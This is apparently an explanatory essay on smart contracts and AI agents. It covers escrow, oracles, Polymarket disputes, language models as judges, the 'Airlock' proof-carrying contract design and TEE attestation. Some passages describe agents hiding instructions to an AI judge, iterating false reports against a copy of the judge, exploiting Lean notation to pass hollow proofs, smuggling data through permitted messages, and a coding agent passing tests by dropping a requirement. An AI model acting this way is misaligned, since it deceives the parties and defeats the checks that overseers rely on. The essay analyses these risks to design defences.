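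The validators who maintain Sui, another blockchain, made a similar decision in May 2025. After a thief took $223 million from Cetus, an exchange, the validators froze most of it. Jakobson's *Sui Validators Vote to Restore $162 Million to Hacked Cetus Users* reports that validators with over 90% of the voting power then agreed to change the network's software and return $162 million. Sui planned to send the money to a wallet that requires signatures from four of its six keys, with Cetus, the Sui Foundation and an auditing firm holding two keys each.

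All three interventions took money from apparent thieves, so they are easy to defend, but they also show that a commitment on such a network holds only as long as the people with these powers leave it alone. It is safe to assume they will for an $800 lunch order, which is too small for a council to intervene. The caterer faces a greater risk from whoever can upgrade the escrow. The assumption is less safe for a very large deposit, or for one whose forfeiture would look unjust to the public. Schelling's house buyer had the same problem, since the seller could pay the third party to cancel the bet. Getting nine of twelve people to agree is harder than paying off one, but a court could order them to act.

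### When the parties want to change the deal

A contract that nobody can alter also binds the two parties even if they later want to change it. Economists see an advantage in this because it can prevent what they call the hold-up problem. Suppose the caterer has spent $450 on ingredients it cannot use elsewhere and still needs to spend $150 on cooking and delivery. If the price isn't locked in, the firm's agent can demand a cut from $800 to $300. The caterer will agree, because it would lose $300 by finishing the job and $450 by walking away. A caterer that expects this won't buy the ingredients.

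*Can Blockchain Solve the Hold-up Problem in Contracts?* (Richard Holden and Anup Malani, 2021) argues that smart contracts can help. The parties could agree in advance on heavy damages for reopening the deal, but courts are often unwilling to enforce such clauses, and the parties can renegotiate them. A smart contract can hold the damages and pay them without a court. In the lunch deal, the locked $800 already gives the caterer much of this protection. The caterer can ignore the demand, deliver the food and collect the full price, as long as it can show that the food arrived.

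*Smart Contracts and the Cost of Inflexibility*, by the legal scholar Jeremy Sklaroff (2017), stresses the opposite problem, that smart contracts are too rigid. Suppose a burst pipe closes the firm's office on Friday and both sides would rather have the lunches on Monday. Two human managers would settle this by phone, and might overlook a delivery that came ten minutes late. Sklaroff argues that ordinary contracts are cheap partly because the parties can leave some terms vague and decide later how strictly to enforce them. A smart contract needs exact terms from the start and applies them every time.

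AI agents should reduce some of these costs, because they can draft long lists of contingencies and negotiate changes within seconds. It is less clear whether they will, because the models in ContractSim seldom added contingencies unprompted.

One compromise is to let the contract accept new terms if both agents sign them. That would deal with the burst pipe but bring back hold-up, at least where the firm can block payment. Allowing changes to the date but not the price only partly solves this, because the firm's agent could refuse to sign for Monday unless the caterer sent it $300 separately. Courts sometimes refuse to uphold a change that one side obtained through pressure, but the contract checks only that both signatures are valid.

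## How a contract learns what happened outside the blockchain

A smart contract can check a signature because the signature is part of the transaction, but it has no similar way to check whether the lunches were delivered.

Every computer that maintains a blockchain (a node) runs each transaction itself. All the nodes must get the same result, or they would disagree about who owns what. If a contract could check a courier's website to see whether the food had arrived, nodes that checked at different moments might get different answers, and a node that joined the network a year later could not repeat the check. A contract can therefore use only data already on the blockchain. An outside fact gets there when somebody states it in a transaction. The contract can check who signed the statement and when it arrived, but not whether it is true, so a false statement can lead to the wrong result.

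Computer scientists call this the oracle problem. It affects even contracts that deal only in money. *Can Artificial Intelligence solve the blockchain oracle problem?* (2025) points out that a contract that swaps two currencies may have no bugs and still depend on somebody to supply the exchange rate. *Formalizing Oracle Trust Models for blockchain-based business applications* (2022) distinguishes two ways a report can fail. The data can be wrong at the source even if the oracle is honest, or the oracle can lose, alter or invent data on the way.

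Attackers manipulated oracles 41 times in 2022, which cost blockchain-based financial services over $400 million, according to *Design and Evaluation of Multi-Agent AI Oracle Systems for Prediction Market Resolution* (Kota, 2026). In one common type of attack, the oracle accurately reports a price that the attacker has just moved. On the small exchange in the front-running example, a $10,000 purchase raises the token's price from $100 to $121. A lending contract that read the price at that moment would lend too much against the tokens.

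### Who reports, and what the contract checks

The simplest oracle is one reporter named in the contract. The lunch escrow could name the courier company, whose software would sign a "delivered" or "not delivered" message. The contract checks the signature and pays accordingly. Both sides have to trust the courier to be honest and to keep its private key safe. This is often good enough, because a courier with thousands of customers has little reason to lie about an $800 order. The evaluator in the draft agent escrow standard *ERC-8183* is an oracle of this kind.

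A committee makes the contract less dependent on any one reporter. Each member submits a number and the contract takes the median. Suppose three honest reporters put a token's price at $99, $100 and $101, and two corrupt ones say $500. The median is $101, within the honest range. If a third reporter turns corrupt and also says $500, the median becomes $500. In general, a committee of 2f + 1 members can tolerate up to f corrupt ones. A committee gives much less protection if all its members copy their data from the same website. Chainlink, the largest oracle network, uses committees mainly for prices and other data with an official feed.

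Sometimes the fact is already on a website, such as the courier's tracking page. The caterer's agent could forge a screenshot of the page or a record of its encrypted connection to the site, because both ends of an ordinary secure web connection share the same secret keys. Town Crier, which researchers at Cornell University built in 2016, runs a program inside a TEE that fetches the page and signs the relevant part. The contract checks the signature, but the parties have to trust the chip as well as the website.

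DECO, a later design from the same research group, needs no special hardware. A second computer, the verifier, holds part of the secret key while the caterer's agent fetches the page, and the two use multiparty computation to run the connection together. The verifier releases its part only after the caterer's agent has committed to the encrypted reply, when the agent can no longer forge it. The agent can then use a zero-knowledge proof to show that the page says "delivered" without revealing the rest of it. The contract relies on the verifier's signature, so the design is secure only if the verifier doesn't collude with the caterer. Newer systems, often marketed as "zkTLS", mostly follow the same pattern. All of these systems prove only what a website sent, so they can't detect that the page is wrong because, for example, the driver scanned the wrong box.

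An optimistic oracle accepts a claim unless somebody challenges it. Both the claimant and any challenger must put down a deposit. The lunch escrow's 24-hour challenge period is a simple version. The best-known example is UMA, which settles bets for Polymarket, a prediction market where people trade shares that pay $1 if a given event happens. According to Kota, UMA's challenge periods last from two hours to two days, and about 1.5% of claims are disputed.

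This design needs somebody who is watching, knows the truth and trusts whoever settles disputes. Suppose a challenger earns $250 if the challenge succeeds and loses a $500 deposit if it fails. Challenging pays only if the chance of winning is above two thirds. If people think the judges are unreliable, even an obviously false claim may go unchallenged.

On UMA, the judges are holders of its cryptocurrency token. Their votes count in proportion to the tokens they have locked up, and voters on the losing side forfeit some of those tokens. Kleros draws a jury at random, with better odds for people who lock up more tokens. It pays jurors who vote with the majority, partly from the deposits of those who don't. An appeal goes to a larger jury. In both systems the contract checks only how the votes add up, so the parties have to trust the majority.

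Voters do best by predicting how the others will vote. *SoK* (2025), a survey of decentralised prediction markets, notes that this usually produces the right answer because the truth is an obvious answer to agree on. But if large token holders visibly back a wrong answer, other voters have a reason to follow them. In late 2025, the five largest UMA voters controlled 45.6% of votes, and the top 13 controlled more than 65%, enough to decide any result.

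### When a false report is worth buying

Whatever the design, a contract is safe from a self-interested attacker only if corrupting the report costs the attacker more than they would gain. That gain depends on all the contracts that use the report.

Suppose five reporters each deposit $10,000 and report whether it rained heavily in a city on Friday. A caterer with an outdoor event can buy a contract that pays $800 if it did. An attacker needs to control three of the five reporters to decide the result. If all three are certain to lose their deposits for lying, bribing them costs about $30,000.

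| Contracts that use the report | Gain from a false report | Cost of corrupting it |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | $800 | $30,000 |
| 37 | $29,600 | $30,000 |
| 38 | $30,400 | $30,000 |
| 500 | $400,000 | $30,000 |

Each caterer sees $30,000 protecting an $800 contract, but the attack becomes profitable at the 38th contract, when the total at stake reaches $30,400. The same problem arises when one deposit backs many promises, but it is harder to prevent here because anyone can write a contract that relies on a public report without asking the reporters. An attacker can also buy hundreds of the contracts before corrupting the report.

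*The Oracle Is Not Enough* (Liu, Yang and colleagues, 2026) explains that prediction markets make this kind of purchase especially cheap. Once everyone knows an event did not happen, "Yes" shares sell for almost nothing. An attacker could buy a million of them at two cents each for $20,000, and a false "Yes" result would make them worth $1 million.

Rewarding reporters for exposing a bribe can make bribery more expensive. Suppose that any of the five reporters can raise an alarm, and that an honest higher court then gives that reporter the $30,000 that the liars forfeit. The attacker now has to pay each of the five at least $30,000 to keep quiet, or $150,000 in total. According to Kota, the bribe needed under Chainlink's design likewise grows faster than the sum of the deposits.

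A token vote with no appeal doesn't meet the condition so easily. The system treats the winning side as correct, so voters who push through a false result keep their tokens. To deter this, UMA relies on the expectation that a scandal would lower the token's price. If an attacker's tokens are worth $50 million and the scandal costs them a fifth of their value, the attacker loses $10 million, however much money depended on the vote. Liu and colleagues add that this loss doesn't compensate the victims. *SoK* warns that each successful attack could lower the token's price and make the next attack cheaper.

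Liu and colleagues propose letting anyone who puts down a deposit appeal the vote to a trusted reviewer, who can confiscate the tokens of those who voted for a false result. For each disputed market, the system estimates what a false result would be worth and holds the vote only after voters have committed tokens worth more than that. It also pays voters for checking the evidence. In simulations based on past Polymarket disputes, using the paper's middle assumption about costs, this payment was at most about $120 for 99% of the markets that the system accepted.

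The proposal brings back a trusted third party, but one that would be needed only when a vote goes wrong. Its weak point is the estimate of the attacker's gain, because the system can count the bets on its own market but not any the attacker may have placed on the same event elsewhere.

### Polymarket's dispute over peace with Iran

Several Polymarket disputes show how token votes work when a lot of money is at stake. In March 2025, a market with about $7 million in trading asked whether Ukraine would agree to a mineral deal with the United States before April. Ukraine made no such agreement, but UMA's voters settled the market as "Yes".

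That August, Polymarket began using a managed version of UMA's oracle, which limits who may propose a result. *Resolution Is Not Settlement, Part I* (2026) found that one address made 45% of the proposals in November 2025 and the top five made 71%. From September to November, about 99.8% of first proposals matched the final result. This match rate is weak evidence of accuracy, because a proposal that nobody challenges automatically becomes the final result.

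A much larger dispute followed in June 2026, after the United States and Iran announced an interim agreement. On the night of 14 June, somebody proposed settling Polymarket's contracts on a permanent peace deal as "Yes", and other token holders challenged the proposal. According to Dina's *Polymarket's $345 million Iran peace bet is stuck* (2026), $345 million was at stake. The total had reached almost $480 million by the time the market closed, according to NEWSru.co.il's *Меморандум о прекращении огня между США и Ираном вызвал конфликт* (2026).

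The argument was mostly about what "permanent" meant. The rules excluded temporary ceasefires and required an agreement to state that the conflict had ended or would end permanently. According to 杨's *Polymarket伊朗和平合约陷争议*, an article for a Chinese financial news site, the case against a permanent end was that the agreement reopened the Strait of Hormuz for only 60 days and nobody had formally signed it. The case for one was that Pakistan's prime minister had called it an immediate and permanent end to military operations. Trading stayed open during the dispute, so people could also bet on how the vote would go.

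UMA's voters chose "Yes". NEWSru.co.il reports that 565 participants took part. One of the losing traders calculated that the seven largest participants controlled more than half of the votes. UMA lets people vote on markets where they have placed bets, and at least three wallets that had bet on "Yes" voted for it.

An honest voter could have read the rules either way, so none of this proves that the result was corrupt. But the voters did not have to reveal who they were or what they stood to gain, so the losers could not tell whether a vote was honest or self-interested. The losers said that Polymarket had ignored their complaints and that they would go to court. The system of challenges and votes was still in use in early December, when another contract went to final review after traders had challenged two proposals to settle it as "Yes", according to EconoTimes' *Polymarket Puts Bitcoin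 (BTC) Contract on Satoshi Wallets Into Final Review*.

### When everyone knows the facts and still disagrees

Better sensors, more reporters and larger deposits help get clear facts onto the blockchain, but they do little to resolve disputes between people who have the same evidence and disagree about what the contract means.

Another Polymarket case from 2026 shows the difference. The market asked whether Strategy, a company that holds a large amount of bitcoin, would sell any by 31 May. Protos' *Strategy’s BTC sale sends Polymarket into disarray* reports that Strategy sold 32 bitcoin between 26 and 31 May but disclosed the sale on 1 June. Nobody disputed these dates, only whether the public also had to know about the sale by 31 May.

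The market settled as "No", with 98.6% of the voting power in favour, according to MEXC's *Polymarket upholds ‘No’ ruling in disputed Strategy Bitcoin sale market* (2026). The same sale then counted as a "Yes" in the market for June. On 3 July, two traders took the dispute to court anyway, suing Polymarket in New York rather than the anonymous voters. The Defiant's *Traders Sue Polymarket, CEO Coplan Over Strategy Market Decision* reports their allegation that the company changed the question by adding a "clarification" afterwards.

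Some contracts have no right answer. *Unravelling the Probabilistic Forest* (2025) mentions a market on the 2024 World Blitz chess championship, where the organisers declared two winners but the contract could pay out on only one. Another market, with over $200 million in trading, was on whether Ukraine's president would wear a suit before July 2025. He wore a dark jacket, shirt and trousers to a NATO summit, and traders could not agree on whether that was a suit. Even a near-unanimous vote in such a case would show only how voters chose to read the contract, not that the traders had agreed to that reading.

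The lunch contract would have the same problem if it required "good quality" food. The agents could replace the phrase with conditions that are easier to check, such as 40 meals, delivered by noon, at 60°C or above. This makes the outcome more predictable, but the caterer could meet every condition and still deliver food that nobody wants to eat. The contract could instead define good quality as an average rating of at least four out of five from the people who ate the lunches. Their ratings would then decide by definition whether the food was good, but they work for the firm and might rate it badly to get it free. Making only $100 of the price depend on quality would limit what either side could gain by cheating.

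### Language models as judges

A language model can read a vague contract and give a verdict within seconds, for much less than a human arbitrator would charge. It can't run inside an ordinary smart contract, because every node would have to repeat the computation and get exactly the same answer. Somebody has to run it elsewhere and report the verdict, so the parties have to trust the operator as well as the model, unless hardware attestation or a cryptographic proof can show which model ran and what instructions it was given.

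Kota tested three models on 1,189 questions from Kalshi, a prediction market whose own staff settle its bets. The models were a small OpenAI model, DeepSeek V3 and Llama 3.3 70B, all well behind the best models of late 2026. Each model got the same search results, and its answer counted as correct if it matched Kalshi's.

| Method | Correct answers |
|---|---|
| Best single model | 82.4% |
| Separate votes, weighted by confidence | 83.4% |
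| Vote after seeing one another's arguments | 76.1% |

The three models tended to fail on the same questions. When DeepSeek was wrong, Llama was also wrong 77% of the time. If the three models' mistakes had been independent, a simple majority would have been right about 91% of the time. A panel of models is therefore a much weaker safeguard than a committee of the same size whose members make independent mistakes.

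At 83.4% accuracy, about one in six $800 payments would go to the wrong party. When the models all agreed and were confident, which happened on 47% of questions, they were right 97.9% of the time. Kota suggests settling those questions automatically and sending the rest to people. The rule was derived from the same questions Kota tested it on, so it might do slightly worse on new ones. The weighted vote was also much more accurate on sports questions (93%) than on questions about companies (58%).

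*Can LLMs Help Decentralized Dispute Arbitration?* (Wen, Zhou and Huang, 2026) tested five models on 259 Polymarket disputes. The models could search the web, but only for information from before UMA's vote. They agreed with UMA's final result in 71% to 90% of cases, with DeepSeek V3.1 agreeing most often. This measures how well a model predicts UMA's rulings, so a model that answered correctly on the Ukrainian mineral deal, where UMA ruled incorrectly, would have counted as wrong.

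Wen and colleagues also asked each model every question three times. Qwen Max was very consistent on 96% of the disputes, while GPT-4o was on only 64%. If a judge is as inconsistent as GPT-4o, a party that expects to lose has a reason to ask for another run.

Both studies used public events that news organisations had covered. The evidence about a private lunch order would come mostly from the firm and the caterer, who each want a particular verdict. Neither study had anyone try to deceive the models, so the accuracy figures are weak evidence of how well a model would cope with a dishonest party.

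Some evidence suggests that models are easy to mislead. In Kota's test, accuracy fell when the models read one another's arguments, because models that were confident but wrong persuaded others to abandon correct answers. This happened without any attempt to deceive. A caterer's agent could deliberately mislead the judge by inventing receipts or hiding instructions to the judge in its delivery report.

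If the judge is a public model with published instructions, the caterer's agent could also test versions of a false report on its own copy of the judge until one succeeds. Kota puts the cost of UMA's experimental AI judge at about half a cent per question, so a thousand attempts would cost about $5, while the escrow holds $800. Keeping the judge's instructions secret would make this harder, but then neither agent could inspect them before signing.

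A right of appeal to a human would limit the damage. If an appeal costs $100, it makes sense for an $800 order, but not for the payments of a few cents that make up most agent commerce today.

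## Binding actions beyond payments

Even with an oracle that never made a mistake, a smart contract could respond to a breach only by moving money or changing a record on its own blockchain. If the caterer's agent sells the firm's staff list to an advertiser, the contract can take the caterer's deposit, but the advertiser keeps the list. *Smart Contract Templates* (Clack and Bakshi, 2016) points out that a network can enforce only the obligations under its control, and that it rarely controls objects and actions in the physical world.

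### What a smart contract can carry out, penalise or miss

A deal like the lunch order can include promises on both sides of this limit:

| Promise | What a smart contract can do |
|---|---|
| The caterer gets $800 unless the firm objects within 24 hours | Carry it out |
| The caterer leaves its deposit in place for 30 days | Carry it out |
| The lunches arrive by noon | Withhold the price if an oracle reports that they did not |
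| The caterer does not sell the staff list | Take the deposit if somebody discovers the sale and reports it |
| The caterer deletes the list after the job | Usually nothing, because nobody can see a hidden copy |
| The firm's agent chooses caterers on merit and takes no secret commission | Usually nothing, because nobody can see its reasons |

Better evidence can make a hidden breach punishable. The firm could add an invented employee with a working phone number to the caterer's copy of the list. If an advertiser calls that number, the caterer has probably leaked the list. But a secret copy leaves no trace until somebody uses it. If only 1% of secret sales were detected, the deposit would have to exceed $50,000 to outweigh a $500 gain.

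Putting a token for a physical object on the blockchain doesn't solve the problem, because a contract can transfer the token for the caterer's van while the van stays in the caterer's garage. *Why blockchain and smart contracts need semantic descriptions* (2021) adds that a blockchain can stop people from spending the same coin twice, but only the legal system can deal with an object that has tokens in several systems.

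A blockchain can control a device if the manufacturer builds the device to respond to it. Nick Szabo, who coined the term "smart contract" in the 1990s, gave the example of a car bought on credit. In *Nick Szabo's Papers and Concise Tutorials*, the lender also has electronic access to the car, and the buyer's final payment ends that access. Bitcoin Wiki's *Smart Property* describes a car whose computer responds only to an ownership key that people can trade through Bitcoin, though neither this design nor Szabo's would stop a thief from towing the car away.

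Most of what AI agents do goes through software, where access is easier to restrict. *On and Off-Blockchain Enforcement Of Smart Contracts* (Molina-Jimenez, Ng and Solaiman, 2018) suggested letting a blockchain enforce some parts of a contract and trusted third parties enforce the rest. The most developed attempt to do this for AI agents is *Proof-Carrying Contracts*, by Carlo Ciliberto, Alessandro Rudi and Enrico Tassi.

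### A travel agency's agent inside the Airlock

In the paper's main example, a family's agent hires a travel agency's agent to arrange a three-night trip and a visa. The agency's agent works inside the Airlock, a sealed environment whose code both sides can check through hardware attestation. It can affect the outside world only by asking the Airlock to run a tool, such as one that books a hotel or sends a document. The Airlock keeps the family's passport, and the agency's agent never sees its contents.

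The contract has three clauses that must hold at every moment:

- The agent commits at most €2,000, including fees.
- The passport goes only to the consulate.
- Every hotel the agent books has a recorded rating of at least 7 out of 10.

The Airlock also holds the agency's €300 fee in escrow, separate from the budget. The agency gets it once the agent has booked all three nights and the consulate has granted the visa. If the consulate refuses, or 30 days pass first, the family gets the €300 back.

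The agent has to submit a proof with every tool call. It writes the proof in Lean, a programming language for mathematical proofs that a computer can check. The Airlock itself writes the statement to be proved, using the clauses, the information the agent can see, and a model of what the tool might do. Let C(s) mean that the clauses hold in state s, and let D(s, s′) mean that a call starting in state s could pass through state s′. For every starting state that obeys the clauses and fits what the agent can see, the proof must show that

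D(s, s′) implies C(s′), for every s′.

The proof must also show that the model allows at least one s′. Otherwise a call that the model didn't cover would pass automatically, since any statement about all possible results is true when there are none. Checking takes time, so the proof must also cover changes that could happen before the call runs.

Suppose the agent wants to book Hotel Aurora, rated 8, for the first night at €900, and has committed nothing so far. According to the tool's model, the records will either stay the same or gain one €900 booking. Either way, the total stays under €2,000 and the passport is unaffected. The agent can prove this, so the Airlock books the room. A fixed limit of €600 a night would also protect the budget, but it would block this booking even if the agent could get the other two nights for €500 each.

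The agent then reads an email that claims to come from the visa office and asks for the passport at a new address. It believes the email and tries to send the passport there. Sending it requires a proof that the address is on the approved list. The address isn't on the list, so the Airlock rejects the call without having to recognise the email as a fraud. When the agent sends the passport to the consulate instead, the proof succeeds.

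The agent tries to collect its fee while the visa is pending, and the Airlock rejects that call too. Once the consulate grants the visa, the agent proves that the records show three booked nights and a visa, and the Airlock pays the €300 without requiring the family's approval.

Some clauses could fail while the agent does nothing, so the Airlock also acts by itself between calls. In another example from the paper, an agent runs cloud computing jobs on a fixed budget. Suppose the budget is €1,000, and the jobs cost €10 a minute and take up to five minutes to stop, so the Airlock has to keep €50 in reserve for the shutdown. If it checks once a minute, it can let the jobs run until the next check only if the bill so far is at most €940.

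### What the theorems guarantee

Under the commitment theorem, all the clauses hold at every instant from the contract's start until it closes, whatever calls and proofs the agent submits. The reasoning is by induction. The contract starts in a state that obeys the clauses, and every operation the Airlock allows passes only through states that obey them, so the next operation also starts in a state that does.

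Under the completion theorem, a contract has only three possible outcomes. It may never start because its starting conditions weren't met. It may settle, which can happen only if the agent has reached the goal. Or it may terminate for an agreed reason, such as a refused visa. If there is a deadline, settlement or termination begins by then. The theorem doesn't guarantee that the agent reaches the goal or that a bank completes the transfer.

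These guarantees depend on seven assumptions:

| Assumption | What could go wrong in the travel contract |
|---|---|
| The proof checker accepts only valid proofs | A bug lets the agent "prove" that a €2,500 trip fits the budget |
| Each tool's model includes everything the tool could do | The booking site adds a €50 fee that the model left out |
| The Airlock starts the contract in a permitted state and keeps it in one between calls | Work begins before the family has paid in the €300 |
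| The Airlock runs exactly the call it checked | It checks a €500 booking and then makes a €5,000 one |
| The Airlock's records stay true of the world | A hotel cancels, but the records still show a room |
| The clauses and the goal express what the parties want | The bookings satisfy the contract but make a useless trip |
| The agent has no other way to act | The agent uses its own login to the payment account |

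The Airlock has to write the statement itself because an agent could otherwise prove an easier one. The paper cites a case in which AI agents exploited notation changes in a system for submitting Lean proofs. With a trick like that, an agent can submit a valid proof that establishes nothing about the call.

Some of the assumptions depend on outside companies. The Airlock records €900 for Hotel Aurora before asking a payment provider for a virtual card with a €900 limit. Actual spending stays within the recorded total as long as the provider enforces that limit. If the provider lets charges run 5% over, the Airlock has to record €945. A booking confirmation is weaker evidence, because it shows what the booking site reported but can't make the hotel keep the room.

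The paper suggests that, before signing, the parties agree who is responsible for each assumption, such as the payment provider for the card limit and the hotel for the reservation. If an assumption fails, the family needs a court, a deposit or insurance to recover its loss.

### Experts for questions of judgement

No formula can determine whether a hotel is pleasant, so the parties appoint an expert when they sign. The expert is a fixed procedure, such as a specific language model and prompt, and the contract treats its output as true. In the travel contract, the expert rates hotels from photos and reviews.

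In the paper's session, the agency's agent first tries to book Hotel Belvedere, which pays the agency a commission. The Airlock rejects the call because the hotel has no rating. The agent requests a rating and gets a 5. It asks again and gets the same 5, because the Airlock stores the first rating. This removes the incentive to keep asking an inconsistent judge for a better rating.

But the travel contract reuses a verdict only for the same hotel and the same evidence. An agent that could add a photo might get a new rating, so the contract also has to specify who supplies the evidence. The agency also knows the prompt, so it can test flattering hotel descriptions on its own copy of the expert, as a party could with any published AI judge. The paper recommends trying experts on misleading examples before signing. Even then, a proof that relies on a rating of 8 shows only that the expert gave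 that rating.

### Whether agents really cannot break these commitments

The paper's subtitle describes these as commitments that AI agents "cannot break". This is justified for actions that the clauses forbid and the Airlock controls, if the assumptions hold. The theorems assume nothing about the agent's honesty or intelligence, and even a brilliant agent can't prove a false statement to a sound checker. But as agents improve, they also get better at finding bugs in the Airlock, which makes the assumptions about isolation and sound code harder to satisfy.

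The Airlock can stop forbidden actions, but it can't make an agent do anything. If the agent stops working, the family gets its €300 back but has no trip. The agency's promise to arrange the trip therefore still depends on its wanting to be paid.

An agent can also do harm without breaking a clause. Suppose it books the first night for €1,900 at a hotel that is rated 7 and pays the agency a €400 commission. The remaining €100 isn't enough for the other two nights. At the deadline the family recovers the €300 fee but may not be able to get a refund for the €1,900 booking, while the agency has given up the fee to earn the larger commission. The family could prevent this with a clause that allows only refundable bookings until all three nights are reserved, but they would have to foresee the problem.

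Another weakness is that the models leave out some effects. For example, if the agent's language model runs on another company's servers, that company receives everything the agent reads, without any tool call for the Airlock to check.

Permitted messages can also carry hidden information. Suppose the caterer's agent read the staff list inside an Airlock and could send the kitchen only the number of meals of each type. This restriction would prevent an ordinary leak, which a deposit can only penalise. But the agent could still encode phone numbers in the meal counts, and if the tool's model classified those counts as harmless, the proof would still succeed. The caterer could also run another copy of the agent elsewhere, under no contract.

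### Agreements that leave things out

Perfect enforcement makes mistakes in a contract more serious. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield (2018), in *Incomplete Contracting and AI Alignment*, explain why economists consider it routinely impossible to write a complete contract, one that specifies what should happen in every situation. People can't foresee everything, writing down every term costs too much, and an enforcer may be unable to verify some facts. The parties may also leave a gap deliberately, expecting to renegotiate or let a judge decide later, when they know more. Even a simple order for 100 pounds of peas leaves out what happens if a hurricane destroys the crop or the peas arrive rotten.

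Human contracts work despite these gaps because laws and customs fill them. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield imagine a worker who is paid for each box she carries across a room. If a vase appears in her path, she walks around it, even though her contract doesn't mention vases, because she expects to be charged, dismissed or criticised if she breaks it. A robot rewarded only for moving boxes would knock the vase over.

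The Airlock enforces only the written clauses, so an agent inside it has no more reason than the robot to avoid the vase. Modern language models often understand what people expect, and a well-meaning one would fill many of the gaps in the clauses. But the family can't rely on this when the agent works for somebody else.

A general ban on causing damage wouldn't work either. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield note that the boxes might contain medical equipment that patients need urgently, and then nobody would care about the vase.

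The travel contract also has gaps. Its formal goal requires only a suitably rated hotel for each night, so three hotels in three different cities would satisfy it. The agency also earns the same €300 for any trip that meets the conditions, so it has little reason to look for a better one. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield describe a related problem in schools, where paying teachers by test scores can draw effort away from goals that are harder to measure. A fixed salary may then work better.

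Agents that optimise hard are likely to find such gaps. Lorica (2026), in *Maybe we've been thinking about verification backwards*, recalls a coding agent that passed every test after making a database six times faster by dropping the requirement to store data. Szabo (1997), in *Formalizing and Securing Relationships on Public Networks*, noted that security mechanisms can prevent breaches only as far as the specification is complete. AI now makes proofs much easier to write, so the bottleneck has moved to deciding what to prove, according to Tolmach and Klaus (2026) in *The proof is in the spec*.

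*Proof-Carrying Contracts* proposes using other AI agents to draft the clauses, explain them in plain language and search for results that would satisfy the contract but not the parties, such as a flight and a hotel booked for different dates. Both this approach and reviewed templates should catch common mistakes, but the paper tests neither.

### Lean proofs, practical trials and the limit of one agent

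The paper comes with a version of its definitions and theorems in Lean, which has checked the proofs. This is strong evidence that the guarantees follow from the assumptions, but it can't show that a real booking site behaves as the paper's model predicts.

The paper reports no trial with real hotels or payments, and the proofs in its travel session are only sketches. It proposes measuring whether contracts capture what people want, whether agents find proofs before their information goes out of date, and how much useful work agents complete and at what cost. Measuring completed work matters because an Airlock could prevent every unsafe action simply by rejecting all calls.

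Finding the proofs may be the easier part for ordinary bookings. Lazaropoulos and Paraskevopoulou's AI-written proofs for larger smart contracts took hours to produce, but they covered whole programs, while a proof for a hotel booking needs only a little arithmetic.

*Proof-of-Guardrail in AI Agents and What (Not) to Trust from It* describes a simpler kind of gate. The agent runs with an open-source safety filter inside a TEE, which signs a statement that the filter ran. The developers built this for OpenClaw agents and measured the delay and cost. Users can learn from the signed statement which filter checked a response, but not whether the response keeps an agreement.

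*Proof-Carrying Contracts* covers only one acting agent under one contract, and leaves multiple agents and subcontracts to a second paper. That is enough for the travel agency, because the family's main obligation is to pay and the escrow handles payment, but not for two agents that each promise to act if the other does. Ondras's *Lean-Verified Handshake* uses Lean to formalise a way for several agents to make binding promises to cooperate without reading one another's code, but it addresses coordination rather than the effects of individual tool calls.

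Shared resources are particularly difficult to handle. Suppose two agents in separate Airlocks share a €2,000 budget. Each sees that nobody has spent anything, proves that a €1,500 booking is safe, and makes the booking, so together they spend €3,000. To prevent this, each agent's proofs would have to allow for everything the other might spend. If that could be the full €2,000, neither agent could prove that any booking was safe. Giving each agent its own €1,000 would prevent overspending, but then neither could make the €1,500 booking, even if the other needed nothing.

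## How attestation shows what code is running

The Airlock protects the family only if its code runs unmodified, and the travel agency might own the machine it runs on. Attestation lets the family's agent check remotely that the machine is running that code. In the lunch deal, the firm might send its staff list to a program that passes only meal counts to the kitchen, if the firm can use attestation to confirm that the caterer is running that program.

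### One attestation, step by step

Cloud companies rent out virtual machines, which are simulated computers that share a physical server. The hypervisor, the software that runs these machines, can normally read and change everything inside them. AMD's SEV-SNP is a TEE designed to prevent this. Asad, McClurg and Woodhead (2026) explain in *AMD SEV-SNP* that the chip encrypts each virtual machine's memory with a key the hypervisor never gets, and detects the hypervisor's attempts to alter or swap the contents.

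While the virtual machine loads, a separate security processor on the chip computes the measurement. It takes the memory one block at a time, and after block i the running value is

mᵢ = hash(mᵢ₋₁, hash of the block's contents, its address, its type, its permissions).

Changing one byte or loading the same blocks in a different order therefore changes the final value. The measurement covers the firmware, the core of the operating system and the start-up files. It doesn't cover anything the machine loads later, such as programs on a disk, unless the measured code checks their hashes.

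The firm's agent and the caterer's agent can then proceed as follows:

1. The firm's agent sends a random number, the challenge.
2. The caterer's agent, inside the TEE, creates a pair of keys and asks the chip for an attestation. It supplies 64 bytes of its own, here a hash of its public key and the challenge.
3. The chip signs a report that contains the measurement, the firmware version, some settings and those 64 bytes. The signing key comes from secrets that AMD fused into the chip, and AMD certifies the matching public key.
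4. The firm's agent checks the report.
5. If everything is in order, it encrypts the staff list with the public key from step 2. Only the holder of the private key, which should never leave the TEE, can read it.

Step 4 involves several checks. A chain of certificates must lead from the chip's key to AMD's root key, and AMD must not have revoked any of them. The firm's agent should keep its own copy of the root key, because someone controlling the network could otherwise substitute a fake. The firmware must be recent enough to lack known flaws, and debugging must be off. The measurement must match a program the firm has inspected. Finally, the 64 bytes must match the challenge and the public key. Without this last check, an attacker could present an old report or combine a genuine one with their own key.

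Computers already use attestation to control the release of secrets. *Disk encryption using attestation for Confidential VMs* (All Systems Go!, 2026) describes a server that stores the passphrase to an encrypted disk and releases it only to a virtual machine whose identity it has verified.

### Why the hash needs published source code

The measurement is a string of 96 hexadecimal digits. Nobody can tell from it what the program does, so the firm has to know in advance which measurement to expect.

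The firm can find out what code is running if the developer publishes the source. The firm, or an auditor it trusts, reads the code, compiles it and calculates the measurement the compiled program should produce. This works only if the build is reproducible, meaning that the same source always compiles to the same bytes. Asad and colleagues note that a timestamp inside the program, or a library whose version the developer didn't fix, is enough to change the measurement. If the measurements don't match, the firm can't tell whether the cause is a harmless difference or a backdoor.

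When the source is secret, attestation still identifies the program, but the firm has to rely on the developer's account of what it does. SEV-SNP also lets the firm accept any program signed by a particular developer. The firm then doesn't have to approve a new hash after every update, but the developer can sign a different program without the firm's approval, much as the holder of an upgrade key can change a smart contract.

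Reading the source is probably the hardest part, because AI agents miss many flaws even in short smart contracts, and a virtual machine contains an entire operating system.

### Large models on confidential GPUs

Intel's TDX also protects whole virtual machines and works in much the same way. The main difference for a verifier is that AMD's security processor signs the report, while for TDX a protected Intel program called a quoting enclave signs it, with a key that chains back to Intel's certificates (*Proof of Cloud*, 2025).

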